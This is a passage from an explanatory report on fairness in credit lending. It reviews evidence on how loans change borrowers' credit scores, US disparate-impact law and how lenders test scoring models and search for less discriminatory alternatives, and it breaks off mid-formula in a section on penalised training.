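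The best evidence on these assumptions comes from cases where something close to chance decided who got a loan. A lender cannot test them by comparing the people it approved with the people it rejected, because the two groups were different to begin with.

### A second look for rejected applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African lender. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income, and nearly all borrowers had four months to repay at an annual rate of 200%. The lender normally rejected half of its new applicants. For two months in late 2004, its loan officers also had to sort the rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal. A computer then randomly picked 325 of the 787 marginal applicants for the officers to approve.

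The officers often refused, because they had a financial incentive to avoid risk. They lent to 53% of the people the computer had picked and to 2% of the others. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the computer had picked with everyone it had not, to keep the comparison random. The effect on an actual borrower is about twice the difference between these two groups.

The loans had no detectable effect on credit scores. The selected applicants scored 1.5 points higher after a little over a year and 0.7 points higher after two years, both well within the margin of error. The first figure implies a gain of about 3 points for an actual borrower, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to +23.

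The loans did affect whether people had a score at all. Selected applicants were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have one after the first year and 5.9 points more likely after the second. Having a score helped borrowers because the lender was more likely to approve people who had one. The fairness models leave out this benefit because every applicant in them starts with a score.

Surveys 6 to 12 months after the application found larger effects on people's lives. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 percentage points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Their household earnings were higher by about 16% of the median income. Karlan and Zinman suggest that the loans helped people through emergencies that would have kept them from getting to work. Selected applicants did somewhat worse on measures of mental health,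 mainly stress.

None of this showed up in their credit scores. Among applicants who had a score, the score was slightly negatively correlated with the survey's overall measure of how well they were doing. This is a real example of the problem raised earlier, that a policy can help borrowers without raising their scores.

### When the loan itself looks bad

Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found a very different effect in the UK. They studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a high-cost lender between 2012 and 2015. A typical loan was £200 for six months, and annual interest rates averaged more than 700%. As in the earlier study of a UK lender's examiners, they used the nearly random assignment of applicants to stricter and more lenient loan officers, this time to measure how a loan affected the borrower.

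Taking a loan lowered a person's credit score by 4.7% within the same quarter and by 10% after a year. The average applicant started with a score of 539, so these are drops of roughly 25 and 50 points.

The first drop came too soon for missed payments to explain it. In that quarter, the new borrowers were if anything less likely to be behind on their debts. The credit bureau's model apparently treated the loan itself as a sign of financial trouble. Scores fell even for borrowers who did not default, and a year after applying, their average score was almost the same as that of borrowers who had defaulted. This comparison doesn't rely on random assignment, but it is hard to reconcile with a model in which repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150.

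People with very low scores did not suffer the same drop. The lender had a minimum score of 400, which its officers did not always enforce. Applicants just above the minimum were about 25 percentage points more likely to get a loan than those just below it. For these applicants, a loan had no significant effect on the score, either immediately or a year later. Liberman and colleagues argue that such people already looked like bad risks, so taking out an expensive loan gave the credit bureau little new information.

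The researchers changed their conclusion about later repayment. The 2017 draft reported that the average borrower had more court judgments for debt after a year. The later version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), finds that the loans reduced scores and later bank credit but did not affect later repayment. If the later version is right, these borrowers looked riskier to other lenders even though their actual risk had not increased.

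### Changing the record but not the borrower

A loan changes a person's finances as well as their credit file. When a bureau deletes an old entry, only the file changes, so studies of deletions can isolate the file's effect.

US credit bureaus delete Chapter 13 bankruptcies, in which people repay part of their debts, after seven years, and Chapter 7 bankruptcies, in which people give up assets to clear their debts, after ten. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared the two groups around the seven-year mark. Deletion immediately raised the average score by 9 points, from 594. Three years later, it had increased people's credit card limits by $1,328, from an average of $2,784. Deletion had almost no effect on employment or earnings, including among minorities.

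The higher scores did not mean that these people had become safer borrowers. Among people with the same earlier score, those with a recently deleted bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card in the next three years than those who had never filed, 19.3% of whom fell behind.

Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017), in *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, also studied charge-offs, debts a lender has written off as a loss. Deleting a seven-year-old charge-off raised the average score by 15 points in the first year, and deleting a bankruptcy raised it by 14. Card limits and balances generally rose too.

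*The value of a good credit reputation* examines a lender in Chile that offered lower instalments to customers in default. The lender also offered a clean public repayment record to those who owed more than an arbitrary amount. The clean record led these customers to borrow more from other banks and default more often.

A worse record can also cause defaults, as the study of credit checks found for people with earlier problems. So a higher score may help one borrower keep up with payments but lead another to take on too much debt. Feedback models that use credit scores usually assume that a person whose score rises also becomes more likely to repay. The evidence from deleted records gives little support for this assumption.

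The effect on jobs also depends on the country. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research by Bos, Breza and Liberman on people in Sweden who had defaulted on pawnshop loans. Deleting the default from their credit records raised employment by about 3 percentage points and earnings by about 7% over the next year. The effect probably differs from that in the US partly because far fewer people in Sweden fall behind on their debts, so a default stands out more.

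### Why the findings differ

The cost of the loan does not explain the UK results by itself. If heavy interest payments had caused the drop in scores, people with the lowest scores should have suffered at least as much as everyone else.

Expensive loans can still cause other problems. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2018), in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, found that UK payday loans eased cash shortages only briefly and encouraged people to take on more debt. In Malawi, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, found that high-interest loans made through mobile phones did not harm people's financial well-being, but most borrowers repaid late and paid high fees for it.

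Whether other lenders can see the loan seems to matter more than its price. The UK lender's loans appeared in credit files, and most applicants had good enough credit standing for a new loan to damage it. US payday loans generally don't appear in the main bureaus' files, and Liberman and colleagues cite a study by Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman that found no effect of these loans on later scores. In South Africa the loans were visible, but some applicants had files too thin to score, so a new entry could help them.

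The effect of a loan also depends on what a rejected applicant does instead. Someone who can get a similar loan from the next lender loses little by being turned down. In South Africa, the selected group reported 28% more loans in total over the following months, so most rejected applicants apparently could not get a similar loan elsewhere. In the UK study, getting a loan raised a person's short-term debt by about the size of a typical loan, which suggests that rejected applicants had not replaced it.

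All the loans in these studies were small and expensive. A bureau may well treat a repaid bank loan, car loan or mortgage more favourably than a repaid payday loan, so the results may not apply to the types of lenders usually represented in the fairness models.

### Are 75 and 150 realistic?

We can compare the South African and UK results with the models' predictions. Of the marginal South African borrowers, 71.5% repaid in full. With a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default, the predicted average change is 0.715 × 75 − 0.285 × 150, a rise of about 11 points. In the UK, 35% of loans were at least a month overdue, and counting these as defaults gives a predicted average fall of about 4 points. The table also shows the prediction if a rejection lowers a score by 50 points, as Valdrighi and colleagues assume.

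| Effect of approval on a borrower's score, compared with rejection | South Africa | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if rejection costs nothing | +11 | −4 |
| Predicted, if rejection costs 50 points | +61 | +46 |
| Measured after about a year | +3 (−17 to +23) | about −50 |

The South African result is consistent with the standard assumption, but also with a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30, or with no change at all, because an average near zero doesn't show how large the gains and losses were. The result is, however, strong evidence against a 50-point penalty for rejection in this market when combined with the other two values.

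The UK result fits neither version. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points, a repaid loan must have added almost nothing. This calculation is rough because the UK bureau uses a different scale and the borrowers affected by an officer's leniency may not have defaulted at the average rate.

A gain of 75 points for one repaid loan looks too large. In the US bankruptcy data, a 9-point rise in the score corresponded to a fall of 3 percentage points in the predicted chance of default. At that rate, a 75-point gain would correspond to a fall of 25 percentage points after a single repaid loan.

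The 150-point penalty is harder to judge because an old charge-off lowers a score by about 15 points just before it leaves the credit report, but a recent default probably lowers it much more. The penalty does eventually end when the charge-off leaves the report, whereas many models keep it until the borrower repays another loan, so they probably overstate how long a default keeps someone from getting credit.

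If the gain and the loss are both too large by the same factor, the models correctly predict which policies lower a group's average score but overstate the drop. With a gain of 15 and a loss of 30, demographic parity in the worked example would lower group A's mean score by about 4 points instead of 19 (when L = 4G and group B's cut-off stays fixed). If only the gain is too large, more policies would do harm than the models predict. We can't tell which is the case from the existing studies, because none of them estimates separate effects for repayment and default.

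### What is missing for fairness policy

None of these studies reports a loan's effect on later scores by race or sex. Liu and colleagues apply the same score changes to Black and White borrowers, an assumption that therefore remains largely untested. Karlan and Zinman did compare other outcomes for women and men. The gain in employment was similar for women (10.7 percentage points) and men (9.5), but only women had a statistically significant decline in mental health.

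There also appears to be no study that follows borrowers after a real lender adopted demographic parity, equal opportunity or a similar constraint. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) says that researchers studying feedback still need data that track borrowers over time.

The South African experiment is the closest substitute, because giving marginal applicants a second look is similar to lowering the cut-off. But the lender excluded the 705 applicants it considered hopeless, and its officers then chose which of the selected applicants to approve. A lender that had to reach a fixed approval rate might have to accept applicants these officers would have refused, and the results for those applicants could be much worse.

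A market-wide rule could also affect people it does not target. In 2017, US credit bureaus removed all public records except bankruptcies from people's files. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and their card limits rose by 6%. But among people who had never had a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where records had been common. Lenders could no longer see that these people had never had one.

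## What does disparate-impact law ask of a lending model, and which criterion does it resemble?

US disparate-impact law is decades older than the fairness criteria and grew out of employment disputes. A lender can violate it without intending to discriminate, but unequal results alone do not make a lender liable, because the lender may have a good reason for them.

### From a power plant to credit

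Disparate-impact doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Until 1965 the company confined Black workers at a North Carolina plant to the labour department, where every job paid less than any job in the other operating departments. When it dropped this policy, it began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of the labour department. On the day the federal ban on job discrimination took effect, it introduced two aptitude tests for new employees in the better-paid departments.

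A lower court had found no discriminatory purpose and sided with the company. The Supreme Court reversed because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests had much to do with doing the job well. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still performing satisfactorily. The Court told the company to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", but not to hire a certain number of Black workers.

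Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop discrimination against women and extended it to race in 1976. The committees that reported on the 1976 changes referred courts to employment discrimination cases as a guide. From 1977, Regulation B included a statement that Congress had intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply when lenders judge creditworthiness. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an article from a consumer advocacy group, reproduces the wording. Under the official commentary, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects.

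The CFPB deleted this wording in 2026, but Black and colleagues point out that the deletion does not settle what ECOA itself prohibits. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that question. Lower courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and the *Greenpoint Class Certification Decision* traces this to a 1982 appeals-court ruling.

The law is more settled for mortgages. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A non-profit group had claimed that Texas steered tax credits for low-income housing in Dallas towards Black inner-city areas and away from White suburbs. The majority relied partly on the Act's ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because those words describe an action's result rather than its motive.

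The opinion sets out a test with three steps, which it takes from a 2013 federal housing regulation:

1. The challenger proves that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. The challenger can still win by proving that another practice would serve that interest with a less discriminatory effect.

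Courts use much the same steps in ECOA cases. Black and colleagues note that the duty falls on lenders, not on the companies that sell credit scores. A lender that buys a score is therefore responsible for the results.

### Showing that a practice causes a disparity

The lender in the worked example has an adverse impact ratio of 0.375. In 1978 the federal agencies that enforce employment law said they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This guideline is a rule of thumb, and credit law has never formally adopted it.

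Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, report that courts disagree about whether a disparity must be large as well as statistically significant. Many lenders apply a size threshold anyway, and some commentators suggest 0.90 for loan approvals. The 2023 ratio for Black mortgage applicants, 0.89, is above four-fifths but just below 0.90. The example lender is far below both thresholds, and the 50-point gap in its approval rates is more than 22 times the standard error, too large to be plausibly due to chance.

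Real challengers rarely have such clear figures. In *A.B. & S. Auto Service, Inc. v. South Shore Bank of Chicago* (1997), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a Black business owner sued a bank that had refused him a $230,000 loan partly because of his criminal record. He used national arrest statistics to argue that considering such records had a disparate impact on Black men. The court said that challengers usually compare a group's share of applicants with its share of the people accepted (50% and 27% for group A in the worked example). The business owner had no such figures for the bank, and he had not shown that its applicants resembled the general population. The judge acknowledged that ECOA had put the business owner in a difficult position, because it stops most lenders from asking about race.

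A challenger must also say which practice is responsible. In *Chavers v. Option One Mortgage Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2008), borrowers met this requirement by pointing to the extra charges that a mortgage lender let its staff add at their discretion, rather than to its pricing as a whole. With an automated lender, the practice could be the whole model, one of its inputs or the cut-off. These are all in software, so an expert with access could change one, rerun the same applications and measure the difference.

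Deciding what counts as a cause is harder when the groups already differ. The lender in the example could argue that group A's weaker finances cause the disparity, not the cut-off. Duke Power could have made a similar argument, since segregated schooling helped explain why fewer Black workers had diplomas. But the company's own rule still kept them out of the better jobs. By that reasoning, the lender's cut-off causes the disparity in the example.

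This argument has become less secure since 2015, when the Supreme Court called for a "robust causality requirement" in *Inclusive Communities* so that defendants are not held liable for racial disparities they did not create. The majority worried that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co.* (2019), the Fifth Circuit read this language as stricter than the housing regulation and upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with government housing vouchers.

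According to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Discriminatory Effect*, a challenger in that circuit must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced its policy caused the disparity, or that the policy caused the minority group to become the dominant group among those affected. In the worked example, group A accounts for 700 of the 900 people rejected, but a court might still ask whether the cut-off or the applicants' finances caused those rejections. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that the causation requirement has led courts to analyse disparate impact without considering history. This matters for credit because a family's past exclusion may partly explain a low score today.

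### What counts as a good reason?

Coots and colleagues say that creditworthiness is the only business objective that courts have accepted as a justification for unequal lending outcomes. They cite three cases, but their claim goes further than the rulings do. Ritter (2012), in *Do We Still Need the Equal Credit Opportunity Act?*, similarly says that a practice that produces unequal outcomes must be related to creditworthiness and serve a legitimate and necessary business objective.

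The South Shore Bank case comes closest. The court said that a lender must show a "manifest relationship" between its practice and the applicant's creditworthiness, and that the practice should make the lender's credit evaluations more predictive. But the court had already rejected the business owner's claim for lack of statistics, so it considered the bank's reasons only for the sake of argument. It also accepted a reason other than creditworthiness. The Small Business Administration, which would have guaranteed the loan, required lenders to consider an applicant's criminal record.

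Another of the cases, from a federal appeals court in 1998, concerned retaliation rather than disparate impact. A man claimed that a credit-card company had sued him over an unpaid debt in retaliation for an earlier lawsuit. In rejecting his claim, the court quoted a congressional report, according to which ECOA was aimed at decisions based on "characteristics unrelated to creditworthiness". The quotation is useful evidence of what Congress wanted, but the court did not have to decide which justifications a lender may use.

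Coots and colleagues also cite *Miller v. Countrywide Bank, N.A.* (2008), a federal district court decision from Massachusetts, to show that "market forces" are not a valid excuse. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, calculated a rate from each borrower's risk and then let brokers and loan officers add charges unrelated to risk. The borrowers who sued said this made Black customers more than three times as likely as White ones to get a high-cost home loan. Countrywide replied that it was selling loans for what people would pay. The judge called this argument "troubling" and let the case go ahead. But at that stage she had to assume that the borrowers' allegations were true, and she discussed market forces mainly to decide whether the borrowers had identified a specific enough policy.

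None of these courts accepted higher profit by itself as a justification, so Coots and colleagues' reading is a reasonable prediction, though Coots and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet litigated the question for algorithmic pricing. The prediction is weaker for mortgages, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Inclusive Communities* that entrepreneurs "must be given latitude to consider market factors". The Court was referring to housing developers, but a mortgage lender would certainly cite the passage.

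The lender in the worked example has a strong defence, because its score is equally accurate in both groups and its cut-off is its break-even point. But a good score does not justify every cut-off. If the same lender required a 91% chance of repayment although its losses had not changed, the adverse impact ratio would fall to 0.17, and the lender would reject 400 people in the second band on whom it expected to make money. Its need to avoid losses could not explain those rejections. A similar problem arose in *Griggs*, where Duke Power's pass marks would have screened out about half of all high-school graduates.

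Courts may accept much weaker evidence than this lender has. The South Shore Bank court relied on the idea that a criminal record reflects on a person's judgement and character, and on the owner's admission that some of his arrests had involved bad judgement. It did not ask for data showing that people with criminal records default more often, though a statistician would want to know whether a record predicted repayment.

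### Could another practice do the job with a smaller disparity?

Even a well-justified model is unlawful if the challenger can prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In the Texas case, the trial court required the state to prove that there was none. An appeals court reversed this, and the Supreme Court's test puts the burden on the challenger. This makes it harder to win a case against an automated lender, because outsiders seldom have the data needed to build an alternative model.

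The lender in the example has little room for improvement if it can only move its cut-off. Approving the third band in both groups would raise the ratio from 0.375 to 0.67 but cut profit from 625G to 125G, and a court is unlikely to accept that as serving the same purpose.

New information could change this. Suppose the lender could buy records of rent payments that divided the third band in each group into two equal halves, one where 90% would repay and one where 20% would. The lender could then approve the better half, which is 150 more people in group A and 50 more in group B.

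| | Existing model | Model with rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 30% | 45% |
| Approval rate, group B | 80% | 85% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.375 | 0.53 |
| True positive rate, group A | 56% | 85% |
| True positive rate, group B | 92% | 98% |
| Profit, before the cost of the records | 625G | 725G |

If the records cost less than 100G, the lender would have no good reason to keep the existing model. The new model's ratio is still well below four-fifths, but the law only requires the alternative to reduce the disparity.

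Cases are harder when the alternative costs the lender money. Approving a random tenth of the third band would raise the ratio to 0.41 and cost 50G, or 8% of profit. Gillis and colleagues found that some courts and regulators require the alternative to be "equally effective", others "approximately equally effective", and others only to serve the same purpose. Approving the random tenth would not be "equally effective" but could arguably serve the same purpose. Federal housing officials rejected the "equally effective" wording in their 2013 rule, but no regulator has said how much accuracy or profit a lender must give up.

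### How the law compares with the fairness criteria

No fairness criterion matches the whole three-step test, but several of them correspond to parts of it.

| Criterion | Single cut-off of 0.80 in the example | Place in disparate-impact law |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails: 30% and 80% approved | A violation is the usual starting evidence, but the lender can justify it |
| Conditional demographic parity | Passes if the comparison is within score bands | Common in cases about loan prices |
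| Calibration within groups | Passes | Strong support for the lender's justification |
| Equal opportunity | Fails: 56.4% and 91.9% | No step requires it |
| Equalised odds | Fails | No step requires it |

Challengers start from something like demographic parity, and Gillis and colleagues likewise use the difference in approval rates when they turn the doctrine into a test for algorithms. Some lending cases start from a narrower comparison. Procaccini (2013) describes lawsuits after the financial crisis in which borrowers complained that they had received worse terms than White borrowers with similar risk profiles. The example lender would win such a case because it treats people in the same score band alike.

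The lender's justification is close to calibration but less exact. A court asks whether the score is related to creditworthiness, and a score can meet that standard overall while misjudging one group. The race-blind model that Coots and colleagues built, for example, predicted default but overestimated women's risk. Coots and colleagues would treat a price difference that creditworthiness cannot explain as possible disparate impact, which brings the law closer to calibration. Under the 1978 employment guidelines, a test may similarly be unfair if one group scores lower but does not perform correspondingly worse on the job.

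A calibrated score could also fail a disparate-impact challenge. If the lender replaced its scores for the top three bands with each group's average, a challenger could point to the original four-band score as a more profitable and less discriminatory alternative.

### Should courts compare error rates?

The best legal argument for equal opportunity starts from the word "qualified". *Griggs* concerned people who could do the job but could not pass the test. The South Shore Bank court asked how many Black people with criminal records were otherwise qualified for a loan. If a qualified applicant is one who would repay, then comparing approval rates among qualified applicants means comparing true positive rates. In the example, these rates differ widely between groups, and the difference in base rates cannot by itself justify the gap.

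In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues more broadly that calibration is about what a decision-maker should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how to act. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. The example lender wrongly rejects about six people in group A for every loan there that defaults, while in group B the two errors are about equally common. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but not as proof of it.

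The main objection, made by Corbett-Davies and Goel, is that unequal error rates can result from treating equally risky people alike. Sandra Mayson, another law professor, reaches a similar conclusion about criminal risk scores in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019). If different base rates produce the gap in error rates, it is hard to call the cut-off an artificial or arbitrary barrier.

Unequal error rates are also harder to prove than unequal approval rates. A court can count approvals, but error rates depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes. A challenger would have to estimate those outcomes, and the lender's experts would dispute the assumptions behind the estimate.

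This objection seems decisive against legally requiring equal error rates, at least while lenders rarely approve a random sample of the applicants they would otherwise reject. It is less persuasive against using error rates as supporting evidence. The third step does not specify how to measure a "less discriminatory effect". If two models were equally profitable and had the same approval rates, a court could sensibly prefer the one that wrongly rejected fewer people in group A.

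### Why separate cut-offs are risky

If the example lender wanted to satisfy equal opportunity anyway, it could equalise the true positive rates with a single cut-off only by approving everyone or nobody. Otherwise, it would need a separate cut-off for each group, which means using group membership to decide who gets a loan.

This is a clear case of disparate treatment. ECOA protects members of every racial group, including the majority. Under the most profitable version of equal opportunity in the example, the lender rejects 122 people from group B's highest band, and any of them could point to a riskier applicant who got a loan because of race. The lender's wish to equalise error rates would be a weak defence, since disparate-impact law does not require equal error rates.

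Since 1991, employment law has explicitly banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. ECOA has no equivalent provision, but its general ban on discrimination covers "any aspect of a credit transaction". It makes an exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which can reserve loans for disadvantaged groups under conditions that the CFPB tightened in 2026.

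The same ban applies when using race would make the model more accurate, as Coots and colleagues found. Lenders therefore cannot legally use the most direct remedy for a miscalibrated score, even though the miscalibration may cause a disparate impact.

### Can a lender use race while building the model?

Many methods for reducing disparities use race during development but not in lending decisions. A lender might estimate applicants' race and choose, from several race-blind models, the one with the smallest disparity in approval rates. It might also penalise unequal approval rates during training. In either case, the finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same financial details.

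One argument for allowing lenders to compare a model's effects on each group is that the third step of disparate-impact law, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, would be unworkable without such comparisons. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that "mere awareness of race" does not doom an effort to solve a problem with race-neutral tools. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Pauline Kim, 2022) argues that building a less biased model is not necessarily a racial preference, because applicants have no right to the model the lender would otherwise have used.

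The opposing argument relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. A lender that rejects its most accurate model because of how its results differ by race looks somewhat similar to New Haven.

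An important difference is that the firefighters had already studied for the exam and taken it when the city took away promotions they might have earned. The Court did not object to employers trying to give every group a fair opportunity in the promotion process. Choosing a model before it scores any real applicants is more like designing an exam than throwing out its results. Changing a model's decisions after seeing who was approved would be much harder to defend.

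*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) has made lenders' lawyers more cautious. The Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered individual applicants' race. The Court relied on the Constitution and on a law that covers recipients of federal funds, so the decision does not directly govern private lenders. But it makes separate cut-offs even harder to defend, because the Court rejected the idea that a good purpose excuses the use of race against some applicants.

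The decision offers much less guidance on race-blind models that a lender chose partly for their effects on different groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals-court ruling that had upheld a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although the school board had wanted a more diverse student body. The refusal set no precedent, but it left schools in that circuit free to use such policies. A regulator that pushed lenders towards numerical targets would have a weaker legal position, because the Constitution binds the government directly and *Inclusive Communities* had already warned that racial targets or quotas might raise difficult constitutional questions.

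Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley show in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) that a model trained to reduce a disparity can learn to use other traits as substitutes for group membership, even when group membership is not an input to the final model. In their hiring example, a model that is not given applicants' sex favours people with long hair, which helps some men and harms women with short hair. A lending model that leaves out race could similarly add points for neighbourhoods where many members of group A live.

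The commentary the CFPB adopted in 2026 seems to cover this practice. NCLC quotes it as prohibiting neutral criteria that work as proxies for protected characteristics when a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A lender that raised the weight on neighbourhood only to change its approval rates could be accused of violating this rule. Adding rent records is much safer, because the lender could justify them by showing that they predict repayment, even if it first sought them to help group A.

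## How do lenders test their models and search for less discriminatory ones?

US lenders rarely publish how they test their models for discrimination, so Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. Every interviewee from a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance, but the tests varied widely. Nobody from a smaller lender took part, and people may have described their employers favourably, so practice across the industry may be weaker than the interviews suggest.

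### From a risk rating to a disparity test

Many lenders start by rating how much fair lending risk a model carries. Models that affect consumers more directly get higher risk ratings, so those used to approve or price loans get the closest review.

Staff then review the model's inputs, mainly to prevent disparate treatment. They look for protected characteristics, ask whether each input is intuitively connected to creditworthiness, and check whether any input correlates closely enough with a protected characteristic to stand in for it. Some lenders keep a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear relationship to credit.

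The riskiest models also go through a disparate-impact test, usually with race estimated by BISG. Lenders commonly use three measures:

- The adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average outcomes divided by the standard deviation of that outcome across all applicants. It suits scores and interest rates, which are not yes-or-no decisions.
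- The marginal effect, which gives the gap in percentage points.

In the worked example, the adverse impact ratio is 0.375 and the marginal effect is 50 points. The average scores are 0.47 in group A and 0.805 in group B, and the standard deviation of all 2,000 scores is 0.34, so the standardised mean difference is 0.98. Lenders set their own thresholds for when a gap needs further analysis. One engineer said that testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics too.

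### Do lenders compare error rates?

None of the practices that Black and colleagues report uses equal opportunity or equalised odds. In the closest one, an institution compares a model's predicted default rate for each group with that group's past default rate. It considers the model low-risk if the model would not widen the existing gap between groups.

This resembles calibration within groups but is much weaker, because it compares only each group's average, not applicants with the same score.

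Lenders have practical reasons to prefer approval rates, which are the usual starting point in court and require no repayment data.

### Why lenders test, and who decides what to change

Agencies such as the CFPB can routinely examine a lender's compliance, even without a sign of wrongdoing. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said these examinations motivated their work much more than the threat of private lawsuits did. One lawyer said the institution wouldn't do the review at all without the legal risk. Federal agencies have since cut back this supervision.

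Regulators never specified exactly how to run the tests. Some lenders used this freedom to try better methods, while others did very little. One bank often skipped statistical tests when a model used only ordinary credit data, partly because its staff did not know what they would change.

When a fair lending team finds a less discriminatory model, business executives usually decide whether to adopt it. Many model builders resist any loss of accuracy, and one vendor had heard them argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC mattered. Another vendor pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% to 5% before rebuilding it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a good argument that lenders can tolerate the loss, although a model that starts out less accurate may deteriorate further.

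Many lenders also bar the people who build a model from seeing demographic data, to avoid any suggestion that race influenced it. A separate team runs the disparity test. At some lenders the builders cannot see the results either, so they are told to change the model but not how. One institution gives its builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times might indirectly recover the demographic data.

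### Why less discriminatory models exist

Searching for a less discriminatory model is worthwhile because many models can predict about equally well but make different mistakes, a phenomenon researchers call model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that unless a model is already as accurate as possible, another exists with similar accuracy but different predictions. Lenders can almost always find a model that is less discriminatory than their current one, though finding the least discriminatory model is hard.

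In the worked example, suppose two new models each find 50 safer applicants in the third band, 45 of whom would repay. Either model would add 25G to the lender's profit. If the first finds all 50 in group A, the approval rates are 35% for group A and 80% for group B, and the adverse impact ratio rises to 0.44. If the second finds all 50 in group B, the rates are 30% and 85%, and the ratio falls to 0.35. A lender that looked only at profit would have no reason to prefer the first model.

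### Why removing an input may not help

Most of the lenders interviewed search for less discriminatory models using "drop-one" analysis. They remove one input, retrain the model, measure its accuracy and disparity, put the input back and repeat with the next one.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) argues that examining inputs in this way is unlikely to uncover discrimination or rule out a better model, especially when the model is complex. One reason is that when two inputs carry nearly the same information, removing either one barely changes the predictions, because the retrained model relies more on the other. Removing both might reduce the disparity, but drop-one analysis only removes one input at a time. With 20 inputs, it tests only 20 of more than a million possible combinations.

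Removing an input can also make a disparity worse. The rent records in the earlier example helped the lender find creditworthy people in group A, and dropping them would lower the adverse impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.375. Sometimes it is better to keep an input but measure it differently. Gillis and colleagues give the example of gross income, which can put older applicants at a disadvantage because it ignores differences in tax. A lender could instead give untaxed income more weight than the same amount of taxed income.

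### Training many models and choosing one

A few of the lenders in the interviews train thousands of models with different inputs and settings, discard those whose performance is more than 1% or 2% worse, and pick the remaining model with the smallest disparity. They use demographic data only to compare finished models, and some legal teams are comfortable with that.

Even retraining with the same settings produces different models, because chance affects which data the algorithm trains on and in what order. A lender searching for a less discriminatory model therefore has to decide when it can reasonably stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is less than its cost. If training a model costs $500 and the lender values a one-point reduction in disparity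 at $50,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 points.

The lender does not know in advance how much its models will vary, so the method calculates a limit that the expected improvement is very unlikely to exceed. The lender can show this limit to a court as evidence that it searched long enough.

Gains from training more models shrink quickly because a new model helps only if it is better than all the earlier ones. If every model comes from the same random process, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. In tests on credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that after about 60 models, each additional one improved results by only hundredths of a percent. In several cases, fewer than ten models were enough.

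This applies only to repetitions of one training process. A lender that has stopped finding improvements by repeating that process might still find some by collecting other data or using a different kind of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to illustrate a search across families of models.

### Penalising disparity during training

Instead of hoping that a fairer model turns up by chance, a lender can train for one. Ordinary training minimises prediction error. Penalised training minimises

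prediction error + λ × disparity,

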